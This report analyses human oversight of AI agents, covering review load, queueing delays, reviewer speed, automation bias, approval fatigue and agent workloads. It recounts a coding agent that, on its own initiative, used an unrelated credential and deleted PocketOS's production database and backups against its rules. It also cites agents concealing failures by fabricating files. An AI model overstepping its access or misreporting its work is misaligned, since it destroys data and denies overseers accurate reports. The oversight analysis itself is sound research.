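# Human oversight when AI agents act faster than people can review

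## What overseeing an AI agent involves and how to measure the gap

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, with little or no instruction between them. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. An action is one step that reads or changes something outside the model, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and deal with customers. They rely on people to oversee this work, which means seeing what an agent is doing, judging whether it is acceptable, and stopping or correcting it if not. Oversight is a legal duty for some uses. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use.

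Oversight of this kind takes human time. An agent works at the speed of software, and an organisation can run many copies at once, but review hours grow only when somebody hires reviewers or frees existing ones from other work. Whether people are keeping up is therefore partly something we can calculate, if we have a clear idea of what there is to review.

### One task from instruction to result

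*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. The model reads and writes this text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

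Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, includes a short example. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. The agent runs the project's tests, and three fail. It opens the login code and its tests, edits the login code, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass. The agent then reports the fix to the developer in one sentence, and the run ends.

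The agent took five actions: two test runs, two file reads and one edit. The developer wrote one sentence and got one back. Only the edit changed the code, so a reviewer would look there first. The passing tests are evidence only about what those three tests check. If the edit broke something else, the agent's closing sentence could be the same. To find out, the developer would have to read the edit and know the login code well enough to judge it, and many don't. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They report that one shortcut these developers have adopted is treating test results as a guarantee of correct code.

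Larger jobs can take dozens of actions, and a single large file or long command output can add thousands of tokens to what the model has read. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent did something may have to read the same material. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, puts a strong model's thinking time at tens of seconds per step and most tool calls at a few seconds or less. An agent that acts once every 30 seconds takes 120 actions an hour.

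### Review before, during and after an action

A person can intervene before the agent acts by restricting its tools, agreeing on a plan with it, or setting an approval gate, where the agent must wait for permission. Claude Code offers versions of each. According to Anthropic, the agent in manual mode asks before editing files or running shell commands, so the login task would produce three requests, one for the edit and two for the test runs. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files.

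Only review before an action can prevent it, but the reviewer has to judge the proposal without seeing its result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on the limits of such oversight, points out how much one user has to do at once: pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the agent's choices for accuracy and safety, and anticipate the possible consequences of those choices.

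A person can watch an agent during a run and interrupt it. In Claude Code, one key press cancels the running tool call, and a typed correction takes effect as soon as the current calls finish. Software can do some of the monitoring. Besanson's design includes a monitor that tracks quantities such as accumulated cost and can stop an action partway. Interruption can only prevent what has not happened yet. How much that is depends on the stopping time, which runs from the start of a harmful course of action until someone or something halts it, and includes the time to notice it. Noticing is often the slow part. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

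People usually review short coding tasks after the agent has finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a routine in which the agent edits, tests and hands back the work, and a person then checks it. By then the agent has already acted, but the reviewer can still prevent the next action and undo any damage where possible. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that a developer can reverse the edits, but the copies don't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

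Whether a review happens in time therefore depends largely on when the agent's work takes effect. The developer can wait until after the run to review the login fix if it stays in a draft until they accept it. But if an agent sends emails to customers, a reviewer who reads them that evening is too late to stop them.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used all of these methods. They set controls beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers, so the mix may differ elsewhere. Many deployed systems also run for only a few steps between human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human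 evaluation. A reviewer can still reconstruct a whole run of ten steps. In a run of several hundred, checking every ten steps would mean dozens of interruptions, and checking only at the end would mean a very long review.

### Too much to check, or too fast to stop

People can fall behind agents in volume, when the agents produce more than anyone can check, or in speed, when the harm is done before anyone can react. Either failure can occur without the other.

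*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes how quickly an agent can cause damage. In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, when it deleted the company's entire production database and backups in nine seconds. A 30-hour outage followed. The agent had run into a credential mismatch and, on its own initiative, used an unrelated connection that had permission to delete data. Information Age quotes PocketOS's founder as saying there was no confirmation step. The backups were lost too because they were on the same storage volume. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* adds that the agent's rules forbade destructive commands nobody had asked for, and that the hosting company later restored the data in about an hour from separate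 disaster backups.

More reviewing hours would not have helped PocketOS. Even someone watching the screen full-time would have had nine seconds to understand the command and cancel it, and because a single call did the deleting, it may have been impossible to cancel. Requiring a person to approve that call before it ran could have prevented the loss, provided that person read the request.

If 200 agents each act once every 20 minutes, any one of them is slow enough for a person to interrupt by hand, but together they take 600 actions an hour. At 30 seconds per review, one reviewer would need five hours to check one hour's work, so the volume of actions alone makes it impossible to keep up.

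Volume and speed problems need different remedies, which can conflict. Extra reviewers help with volume but do little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. Approval gates can prevent the deletion, but each one adds a request to a reviewer's queue. High volume can also create a speed problem. When review comes after the action, the hours an action waits for review count towards the stopping time, so harm that spreads slowly enough for a prompt reviewer to catch may be complete before anyone reviews the action.

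### Review load

Review load measures the volume side. It is the number of hours needed to review what agents produce, divided by the reviewer hours available. For a team that reviews full time:

review load = (actions per hour × hours per review) ÷ number of reviewers

If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and one reviewer spends 30 seconds (1/120 of an hour) on each, the load is 600 × 1/120 ÷ 1 = 5. The reviewer can finish 120 reviews an hour, so coverage, the share of agent actions or output that a person examines, is at most 120 out of 600, or 20%. The backlog grows by 480 actions every hour. After an eight-hour day, it is 3,840 actions, which would take the reviewer 32 hours to review.

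*AI Space Physics* (2026), a paper on governing institutions built from AI, calculates the next period's backlog as the current backlog plus arrivals minus review capacity, with a minimum of zero. If arrivals exceed capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit. Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, converts the backlog into a delay by dividing it by the review rate. With 480 actions waiting after one hour, an action taken at that moment is reviewed four hours later if the reviewer works in order.

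When the load exceeds 1, coverage can be at most 1 divided by the load. With a fixed team, each doubling of agent output halves that maximum. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a hard cap on the work admitted to human review, states more generally that if demand grows at a compound rate and capacity does not, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work admitted to review falls towards zero at that same rate.

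All of this assumes that agents keep acting while their actions await review. An agent behind an approval gate stops while it waits for permission, so the queue can never hold more requests than there are agents, but the waiting agents sit idle. If every action needs approval, the fleet in the example slows from 600 actions an hour to 120.

The formula depends on an accurate figure for hours per review, which is easy to set too low. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of workflows that combine AI drafts with human checking, counts the attention an AI route uses as the review time plus the expected rework from errors that reviewers miss. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of reviewed actions later need half an hour of repair by the same person. That adds an average of 36 seconds to each 30-second review and raises the load in the example from 5 to 11.

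The review load also depends on the unit counted. The login task is five items for someone who checks every action and one for someone who reads only the finished edit. A load figure means little unless its user states the unit. Counting only finished edits leaves out anything the agent did along the way that the final edit does not show.

An organisation also can't tell from an agent's accuracy how much of its work people will need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement called READY in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review took equally long, reviewers would spend about a third more time on the first system.

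### Delay before the load reaches 1

When the load is below 1, reviewers can keep up on average, but requests may still wait a long time. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is the review time divided by (1 − load). For a 30-second review at a load of 0.9, that is 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 seconds.

| Review load | Requests per hour | Mean wait, including the review |
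|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 0.8 | 96 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 108 | 5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 114 | 10 minutes |
| 0.99 | about 119 | 50 minutes |

Going from 108 requests an hour to 114 doubles the wait because requests arrive in clumps with gaps between them. A reviewer cannot use the idle time in a gap to review requests that have not arrived yet. Near full load, there are too few gaps for the reviewer to clear the queue.

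The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that one reviewer handles them in order, that review times vary widely around their mean (the standard version uses an exponential distribution), and that the queue has had time to settle. Real review differs from this in ways that can shorten or lengthen the wait. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean time at a load of 0.9 would be 165 seconds instead of 300. Five reviewers sharing one queue at the same load would reduce it to about 76 seconds, because one of them usually becomes free soon. Waits grow longer when agents start together or send several requests at once. The exact times are therefore only rough, but the wait still rises steeply near a load of 1 under all of these changes.

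How much delay is tolerable depends on the action. Besanson compares the expected wait with the time within which somebody can still undo the action before the damage grows. If the wait is longer, escalation, meaning the passing of a selected action to a person for a decision, comes structurally too late. His worked example holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds and denies it if no manager has answered by then. With one manager and 30-second reviews, the simple model gives a mean wait of 600 seconds at a load of 0.95. Even at 0.9, about one request in seven would take longer than 600 seconds, ignoring the relief the queue gets when requests time out. The company would then be refusing legitimate orders even though its manager was idle a tenth of the time. Besanson accepts these refusals because letting orders through whenever nobody is available would remove the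 check exactly when the load is highest.

### Oversight saturation

Reviewers speed up under pressure, but the queue model assumes they give every request the time it needs. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention, so that they over-trust automated output and approve repeated requests with little scrutiny. The activity compounds when several agents are at work, and over time reviewers may also lose the skills the job requires.

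Saturation is hard to spot because the ordinary figures can still look good. The reviewer with 600 requests an hour can clear them all by giving each one six seconds. The queue is then empty, and the log contains a human decision for every action. A manager who calculates review load from the time actually spent gets exactly 1, but the load is 5 when calculated from the 30 seconds a proper review takes. Managers therefore have to use the time a review needs, which somebody must establish separately, when reviewers are not rushed.

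Outcomes also give little warning. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 999 times, and Reid and colleagues note that saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through. Reviewers can also develop approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many harmless ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two programs that screen a coding agent's actions, one escalating five a day to a person and the other five hundred. The second would be safer if the person read the four-hundredth request as carefully as the fourth.

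Asking reviewers how carefully they checked may not help measure the gap. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They did not face a large volume of requests, so the experiment is not direct evidence about saturation, but it is good reason to distrust reviewers' own sense of having been careful.

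The cap in *Flow-by-Flow* limits reviewers to as much work as they can properly do. It is meant to force an explicit decision about what to leave waiting when there is too much work, and so prevent an "invisible collapse of review quality". Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. They suggest tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, escalation and override rates, and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

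Some of these indicators are more informative than others. Queue age shows when reviews are backed up, but not when a reviewer has sped up to keep pace. A low override rate is equally consistent with a well-behaved agent and an inattentive reviewer. Even careful reviewers disagree about many cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found only moderate agreement among reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Planted errors avoid this problem because the right answer is known in advance. For cases drawn from past work, Reid and colleagues suggest settling the answer with ample time and resources, then measuring how many of the same cases overseers catch at their normal workload.

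## How much a person can review

The review load depends on how long a proper review takes. Research on reading speed and code inspection gives a starting point, and recent experiments add evidence from people checking the work of AI agents. Most of the figures come from calmer conditions than a busy approval queue, so they reflect reviewers working near their best.

### Reading speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word per token, the average is about 317 tokens a minute, or 19,000 an hour. A 100,000-token agent log would take more than five hours to read at that rate.

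Textbooks often give 300 words a minute as a reading speed, partly because early experimenters used short, easy texts. In one test, students looking for an awkward word in 30-word paragraphs at primary school level read 309 words a minute. In a similar test with college-level paragraphs, the speed was 212. Brysbaert cites a review which concluded that nobody, even with speed reading, can read more than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding.

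Reviewing takes longer than reading because the reviewer also has to compare the text with the instructions and look up whatever they don't recognise. An honest reviewer therefore can't cover more text than they could read in the same time.

### Lines of code per hour

Careful code review is much slower than reading prose. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the analysis accounted for developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code. If a line averages ten tokens, 200 lines an hour is about a tenth of the speed at which people read prose.

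*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects older inspection studies, including Russell's 1991 study, which covers a wide range of speeds. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The number of errors found per hour hardly changes, so a manager who counts only those errors would not notice the extra ones missed at the faster pace. Assuming errors were spread evenly through the code, an inspector working at 750 lines an hour misses about 22 errors an hour that they would have caught at the slower pace.

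Reviewers may go faster because the code is simple, which would exaggerate the effect of speed. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) uses data from 35 industrial projects whose developers logged their effort and defects as they worked. In five avionics projects, developers reviewed their own code at 709 lines an hour and removed 14% of the defects present. Their colleagues then inspected it at 214 lines an hour and removed 68% of those that remained. At a second company, developers' own reviews removed 25% at 332 lines an hour, and inspections removed 65% at 64 lines an hour. Colleagues probably removed a larger share partly because they had not written the code. The second company's inspectors also worked at less than a third of the speed of the first's but removed about the same share of defects, so no single relationship between speed and defect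 removal applies everywhere.

In a ten-month study at Cisco, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews with a tool whose vendor also published the results. The account in CM Crossroads recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. According to a summary by Conley, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

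At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer covers 300 lines in a 90-minute session. At two sessions a day, a 3,000-line change would take a full working week. Everyday code review may be less effective than these figures suggest, because it is usually less formal than an inspection. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents, cites a Microsoft study in which reviews rarely caught deep errors of logic and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain.

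### Minutes per security alert

For years, security analysts have faced more machine output than they can read. Monitoring software raises alerts about suspicious activity, and an analyst has to decide which are real. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) describes teams that receive thousands of alerts a day and typically have one to five minutes for each.

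In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a paper proposing an AI system for investigating attacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate each high-severity alert. The security centre the paper describes still has hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after filtering. Three hundred alerts at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, which is more than nine analysts could finish in eight hours without a break. Past cases often don't help, because over half of the alerts in the paper's sample were the first of their kind.

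Expertise also affects how quickly people can review. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports triage times over 12 weeks for alerts about faults in Adobe's e-commerce services. On-call engineers who knew the systems took 18 minutes on average, and a central support team took 33. Adding cheaper, less expert reviewers may therefore increase capacity less than adding the same number of experts.

Estimates of how long analysts spend on an alert are rough. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, notes that there is no standard way to measure analyst effort. Most industry figures record elapsed time, which includes waiting. The model assumes that low-, medium- and high-severity alerts take 10, 30 and 60 minutes of effort, and experienced practitioners checked these values.

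Most agent actions are simpler to review than a suspected break-in, but a few hard ones can take up most of the review time. Suppose that 2% of the 600 actions an hour in the earlier example each need a 15-minute investigation. Those 12 actions alone would take three hours of review for every hour the agents run.

### What people catch when they check an agent

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows where a review can go wrong even when no other work is waiting. Each participant did six small Python tasks, and in two of them the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

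Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five.

On 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step, but on 23 it was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant who thought of refunds could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. On five tasks, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

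Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when reviewers caught a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed one. The longer time is a lot for a single function, but some of the difference presumably went into repairs, so 10.8 minutes doesn't tell us how long a good review takes.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the advanced group had only seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall average of 39% is specific to these defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants also said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

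### How attention declines

Psychologists call sustained attention to rare signals "vigilance". In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Someone who watches AI agents has a similar job, with long stretches of harmless actions and an occasional bad one.

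A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion, or its silence, without checking other evidence. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% when pilots had the information to catch the automation's mistake. Extra time alone would not have helped those pilots if they saw no reason to check, but accountability might have. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who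 felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

Approval fatigue starts with the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Some users who appear to be overseeing an agent therefore no longer see its requests. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, it might show a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but not what the script would do. We can't use problem reports to estimate how often approval fails overall, because people don't file reports when it works.

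*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that agents look for another route when a person refuses a request, which can lead to more requests. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

Reviewers also seem to comment less on agents' code than on people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from agents received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those from people. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read the code and find nothing wrong. But Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend over time, with human review comments per line falling in leading open-source AI projects as code output rose. They also quote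 Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Skill loss and the irony of automation

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to monitor the system and step in when it fails. But operators need practice to keep their skills, and the routine work gave them that practice. As the automation improves, failures become rarer and the operator is less prepared to handle them.

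Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, an overloaded user approves requests quickly and relies on shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is correct. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks that would have kept the user's knowledge fresh. The user loses track of what the agent is doing and, over time, loses the ability to judge it.

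Approvals from tired users could also create a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, these approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later agents would then be harder to oversee, even if no developer intended it.

The evidence for the first part of the argument is good. Experiments and interviews both show people accepting work they have not properly checked. For example, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who described the kinds of shortcuts the argument predicts, although the study is exploratory and doesn't measure how many errors people miss because of them.

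The evidence that people are becoming worse overseers, rather than just being poor ones, is weaker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite self-reports, reviews of skill loss in other fields, and a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch an agent's mistake. A closer test is a set of randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all of which reviewers need to do, and they weren't significantly faster on average. However, the experiments show that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill, which is different from losing one they already have.

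Dissanayake and colleagues' results do not settle it either. If using agents quickly eroded judgement, we might expect frequent users to miss more defects, and they didn't. But the study compared different people at one time and relied on self-reported experience. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months, plant errors in what they review, and compare those who still do some of the work themselves with those who don't.

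The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, since studies show that users prefer agreeable models. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give no example of an agent that became harder to oversee because it was trained on careless approvals.

They also argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. I think their case is strongest as a warning about design, because an approval button is a poor substitute for understanding whether or not agents cause lasting cognitive decline.

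### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study one operator controlling several robots use a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. While it works, the person can attend to 27 ÷ 3 = 9 others, so one person can handle 10 agents in total, a fan-out of 10. Each agent needs three minutes of review in every 30, a review load of 0.1, so ten agents bring the load to 1. The time agents wait for review grows steeply as the load nears 1, so the practical number is lower.

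The result depends heavily on the attention time. If agents work alone for the same 27 minutes, the average task times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would give a fan-out of 3.5 for caught defects and 5.7 for missed ones, so the less careful reviewer appears able to handle more agents.

The formula also treats the two times as independent, which is often wrong for software agents. A robot that has driven safely across a field may need only a new destination, but a coding agent that has worked alone for longer has usually produced more code to review. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 lines an hour and its supervisor reviews 200. After 27 minutes it has written 450 lines, which take 135 minutes to review, so the fan-out is 27 ÷ 135 + 1 = 1.2. The fan-out is still 1.2 after a whole day, because the review time grows in proportion to the amount of code. Greater autonomy raises the fan-out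 only if the supervisor reviews a smaller share of the output or the agent produces less per hour.

It is also hard to know how long an agent can safely be left alone. An idle robot is easy to spot, but an agent can keep following a mistaken plan while passing every visible check. An average safe time is of little use when a single action can do serious damage, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

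Attention time also has to include the time a supervisor spends catching up on what an agent has done. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory and concluded that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, a view of its actions, control over it and timely intervention. A supervisor who switches between ten agents has to recover much of this for each one before making a decision.

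### What raises capacity

Hiring more reviewers adds capacity if they review different work, but it is less clear that putting more people on the same work helps. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran a randomised trial during a real software project at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, they assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 inspections, drawing mainly on a pool of 11 experienced developers. They also varied whether one or two teams inspected the code, and whether the author had to repair defects between the two inspections. None of this significantly changed how many defects the inspections found, but some combinations took much longer to finish. Because the inspections were split among several arrangements, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to expect four reviewers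 to find four times as many defects as one.

Splitting work into smaller pieces may be an easier way to improve review. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a report that inspectors found 72% more errors when code modules were smaller. This fits the Cisco limits, though splitting up a large change does not reduce the total amount to review.

Better displays of agents' work have had disappointing results so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested one with 12 employees of a large technology company. Each participant judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. For four answers they saw only the usual list of steps and screenshots, and for the other four they also saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence.

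With the new display, average time per answer fell from 233 to 221 seconds and accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement caused this, since the marks appeared even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting the requirement. The estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but a display that makes people more confident in their mistakes is a poor way to increase how much they can review.

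AI help with reading can also add work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased developers' workload when they tried to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. Besides understanding the code, they had to manage the assistant and check its answers.

Training looks more promising, especially when people learn what they missed. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, and at least one participant had begun to suspect a trap. In ordinary work, a reviewer may never hear about a defect they let through.

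Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting known errors for this reason, along with regular practice without AI and rotation between tasks. They also suggest having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI help, and that work on it stop if they can't. These measures could preserve skill, but they take hours that would otherwise go to review.

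Summaries appear to save the most reading, since a reviewer can read one page instead of a hundred. They can work well when a careful person writes them. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in it. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made the reviewers less alert. The CM Crossroads account favours the first explanation because the vendor looked through 300 such reviews and saw many reviewers disputing the notes.

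An agent often writes the notes that people use to review its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. Unintentional errors can also mislead reviewers. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked an agent to order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the restaurant's website contained only two.

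## How much agents do and how inference prices affect it

Review takes more hours as agents do more work. Few companies publish how much work their agents do, but Anthropic released detailed figures about its own staff in October 2026. Researchers have also tracked the price of inference (running a trained model to produce output). When that price falls, the same budget can pay for more agent work, though buyers often spend the savings in other ways.

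### Four factors that multiply

The hourly volume of a group of agents is the product of four factors:

actions per hour = number of agents × share of time each runs × speed × actions per running hour at normal speed

Speed is a ratio, so an agent with a speed of 2 finishes the same work in half the time. The last factor depends on how the agent works, such as how often it calls tools and how many it calls at once. If that factor counts tokens or lines of code instead of actions, the result is the volume of output.

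The earlier example had 200 agents taking 600 actions an hour. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 120 actions per running hour, so 200 of them produce that total if each runs 2.5% of the time (200 × 0.025 × 1 × 120 = 600). If each ran half the time, they would take 12,000 actions an hour, and the load on a single reviewer would rise from 5 to 100 without the company adding an agent or switching to a faster model.

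Moderate growth in all four factors also produces a large increase in volume. If each grows by half, volume rises about fivefold, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is 5.06. A manager who tracks only the number of agents would see a 50% increase.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The fullest public measurements come from Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They combined employment records, AI usage logs, output measures for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack message patterns, calendars and hiring interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees. Anthropic has rebuilt its workflows around AI, and they think its experience could be an early indicator for other employers.

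According to Park (2026), *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, the researchers counted agent hours only from interactive sessions that employees ran themselves. They included the time of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. They counted time spent on inference and tools but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated human hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week.

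By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 in the research organisation. At six to one, a 40-hour week for one employee corresponds to 240 agent hours, which could be six agents running throughout the working week or one or two running day and night. We can't distinguish these cases from the ratio alone because it combines the first two factors, the number of agents and the share of time they run.

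The ratio depends on debatable choices. If employees actually work 50 hours a week, it drops from 6 to 4.8. An agent that keeps five subagents running for an hour adds at least five hours to the total, because the researchers sum the subagents' time. The total may also count idle waits of under 30 minutes as work.

Agent hours first passed employee hours in March, and by August agent hours per employee hour had grown roughly sixfold. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, the August figure covers only interactive agents, even though the March comparison also included autonomous ones. The sixfold growth therefore leaves out any work autonomous agents did in August.

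Output rose too. Park reports that each engineer was making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Lawyers processed more contracts and sales staff closed more deals. If a commit takes as long to review as before, the review needed per engineer has also grown about fivefold. Hiring more engineers doesn't help much, because each one brings their own agents.

The increase need not come entirely from agents, since commits may have become smaller and Anthropic tripled in size within a year. To isolate the effect of agents, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not. They dated adoption to the first month with at least five agent sessions, and adjusted for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. But they chose when to start,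 and someone may well start using agents just as a large coding project begins, which would itself increase the code they add.

The researchers also checked whether agents' code was worse by comparing code that the same person committed in the same month and directory, some written by an agent and some by hand. Colleagues deleted or reverted the two at similar rates. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but people only revert defects they notice, so the comparison would miss silent defects, like those participants missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, until they caused trouble. Even a low rate of hidden defects could add up, because Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase by June 2026, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*.

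### Agents that wait for people

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. The title quotes an employee's description of the job.

An agent that spends 80% of its time waiting for people to answer it works for 12 minutes of every hour. If it never had to wait, it could do up to five times as much in the same session, without more agents or a faster model. Removing the waits is probably the quickest way for the volume of agent work to grow at a company like Anthropic. It is also risky, because during some of those waits a person checks what the agent is about to do.

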